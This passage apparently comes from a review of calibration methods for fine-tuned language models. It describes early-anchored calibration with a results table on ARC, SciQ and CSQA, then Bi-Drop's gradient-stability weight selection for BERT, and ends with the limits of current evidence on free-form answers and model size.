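*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that improves calibration without repeated passes. The researchers observed that models are often best calibrated early in training. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ science questions, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late point in training, while ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063.

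Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration saves a copy of the model either before fine-tuning or after 5 to 15 steps. It then trains the model with a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions. If the copy gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.7, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. A second penalty pulls predictions towards probabilities based on how closely the copy's internal features for a question resemble the average features for each answer.

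To test the method on shifted data, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and evaluated it on ARC-Challenge, SciQ and CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of questions about everyday situations. Label smoothing and focal loss are the standard changes to training for reducing overconfidence. IB-EDL trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each answer and penalises excess evidence.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, SciQ | Accuracy, CSQA | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, SciQ | ECE, CSQA |
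|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.8% | 92.4% | 72.1% | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing | 76.2% | 90.9% | 72.2% | 0.187 | 0.050 | 0.218 |
| Focal loss | 77.0% | 91.0% | 72.9% | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| IB-EDL | 79.8% | 92.4% | 72.2% | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.161 |
| Early anchoring | 77.6% | 92.2% | 73.1% | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, early anchoring reduced ECE by about half on ARC-Challenge and CSQA and by more than 60% on SciQ, though it lost about two points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. It also improved calibration on corrupted images. This makes it a serious alternative to the stochastic methods, but the language experiments don't compare it with MC dropout, ensembles or temperature scaling, and Xie and colleagues report no likelihoods. Part of the improvement may come from lower confidence overall, which temperature scaling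 could also provide.

### Bi-Drop and the choice of weights to update

Before work on language models turned to adapters, some researchers used dropout sub-networks to decide which of a model's own weights to fine-tune. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Drop*, applied this to BERT and similar models, which are far smaller than Llama. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the same batch of examples twice with different dropout masks.
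2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each weight in both runs.
3. Score each weight by how large and stable its gradient is, and by the size of the gradient relative to the weight.
4. Update only the weights with the highest scores, using the average gradient.

The stability score is the size of the mean gradient $\mu$ divided by the spread of the separate gradients $g_j$:

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{\sum_j(g_j-\mu)^2}}.$$

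If the two sub-networks have gradients of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 3.5. Gradients of 1.2 and −0.2 have the same mean but a score of only 0.5, because they would give updates in opposite directions.

On four standard language tasks, Bi-Drop raised BERT-large's average score from 78.7 to 80.3. Updating a random selection of weights with the averaged gradients gave 79.3, so Bi-Drop's method of choosing weights contributed about one point.

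The gains were larger on related datasets. Tong and colleagues trained BERT-large on 5,000 examples from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on SNLI rose only from 83.4% to 83.6%, but average accuracy on three other test sets for the same task rose from 61.1% to 63.2%. The small gain on SNLI is unlikely to explain the larger gain on the other sets. When they trained on MNLI instead, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on MNLI and 1.0 on the other sets. They did not measure calibration, and the method provides no uncertainty score because it uses the sub-networks only during training.

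### Short answers and mid-sized models

Nearly all the calibration results come from questions with a fixed list of answers, where the model only has to give each option a probability. The largest model had 30 billion weights, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Larger models may benefit less from stochastic inference. On OpenBookQA, Samplawski and colleagues found that the ECE of ordinary LoRA fell from 0.209 with 0.6 billion weights to 0.046 with 14 billion, which left less miscalibration to correct.

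Zhang and colleagues ran one small test with free-form answers, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They generated answers with several masks and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. DALorRA answered 66.9% of questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for BLoB, but BLoB had the better ECE (0.045 against 0.052). The two ranked correct answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.82. The comparison did not include MC dropout, an ensemble or ordinary LoRA. Counting exact matches works for a name or a date, but two correct explanations in different words would count as disagreement.
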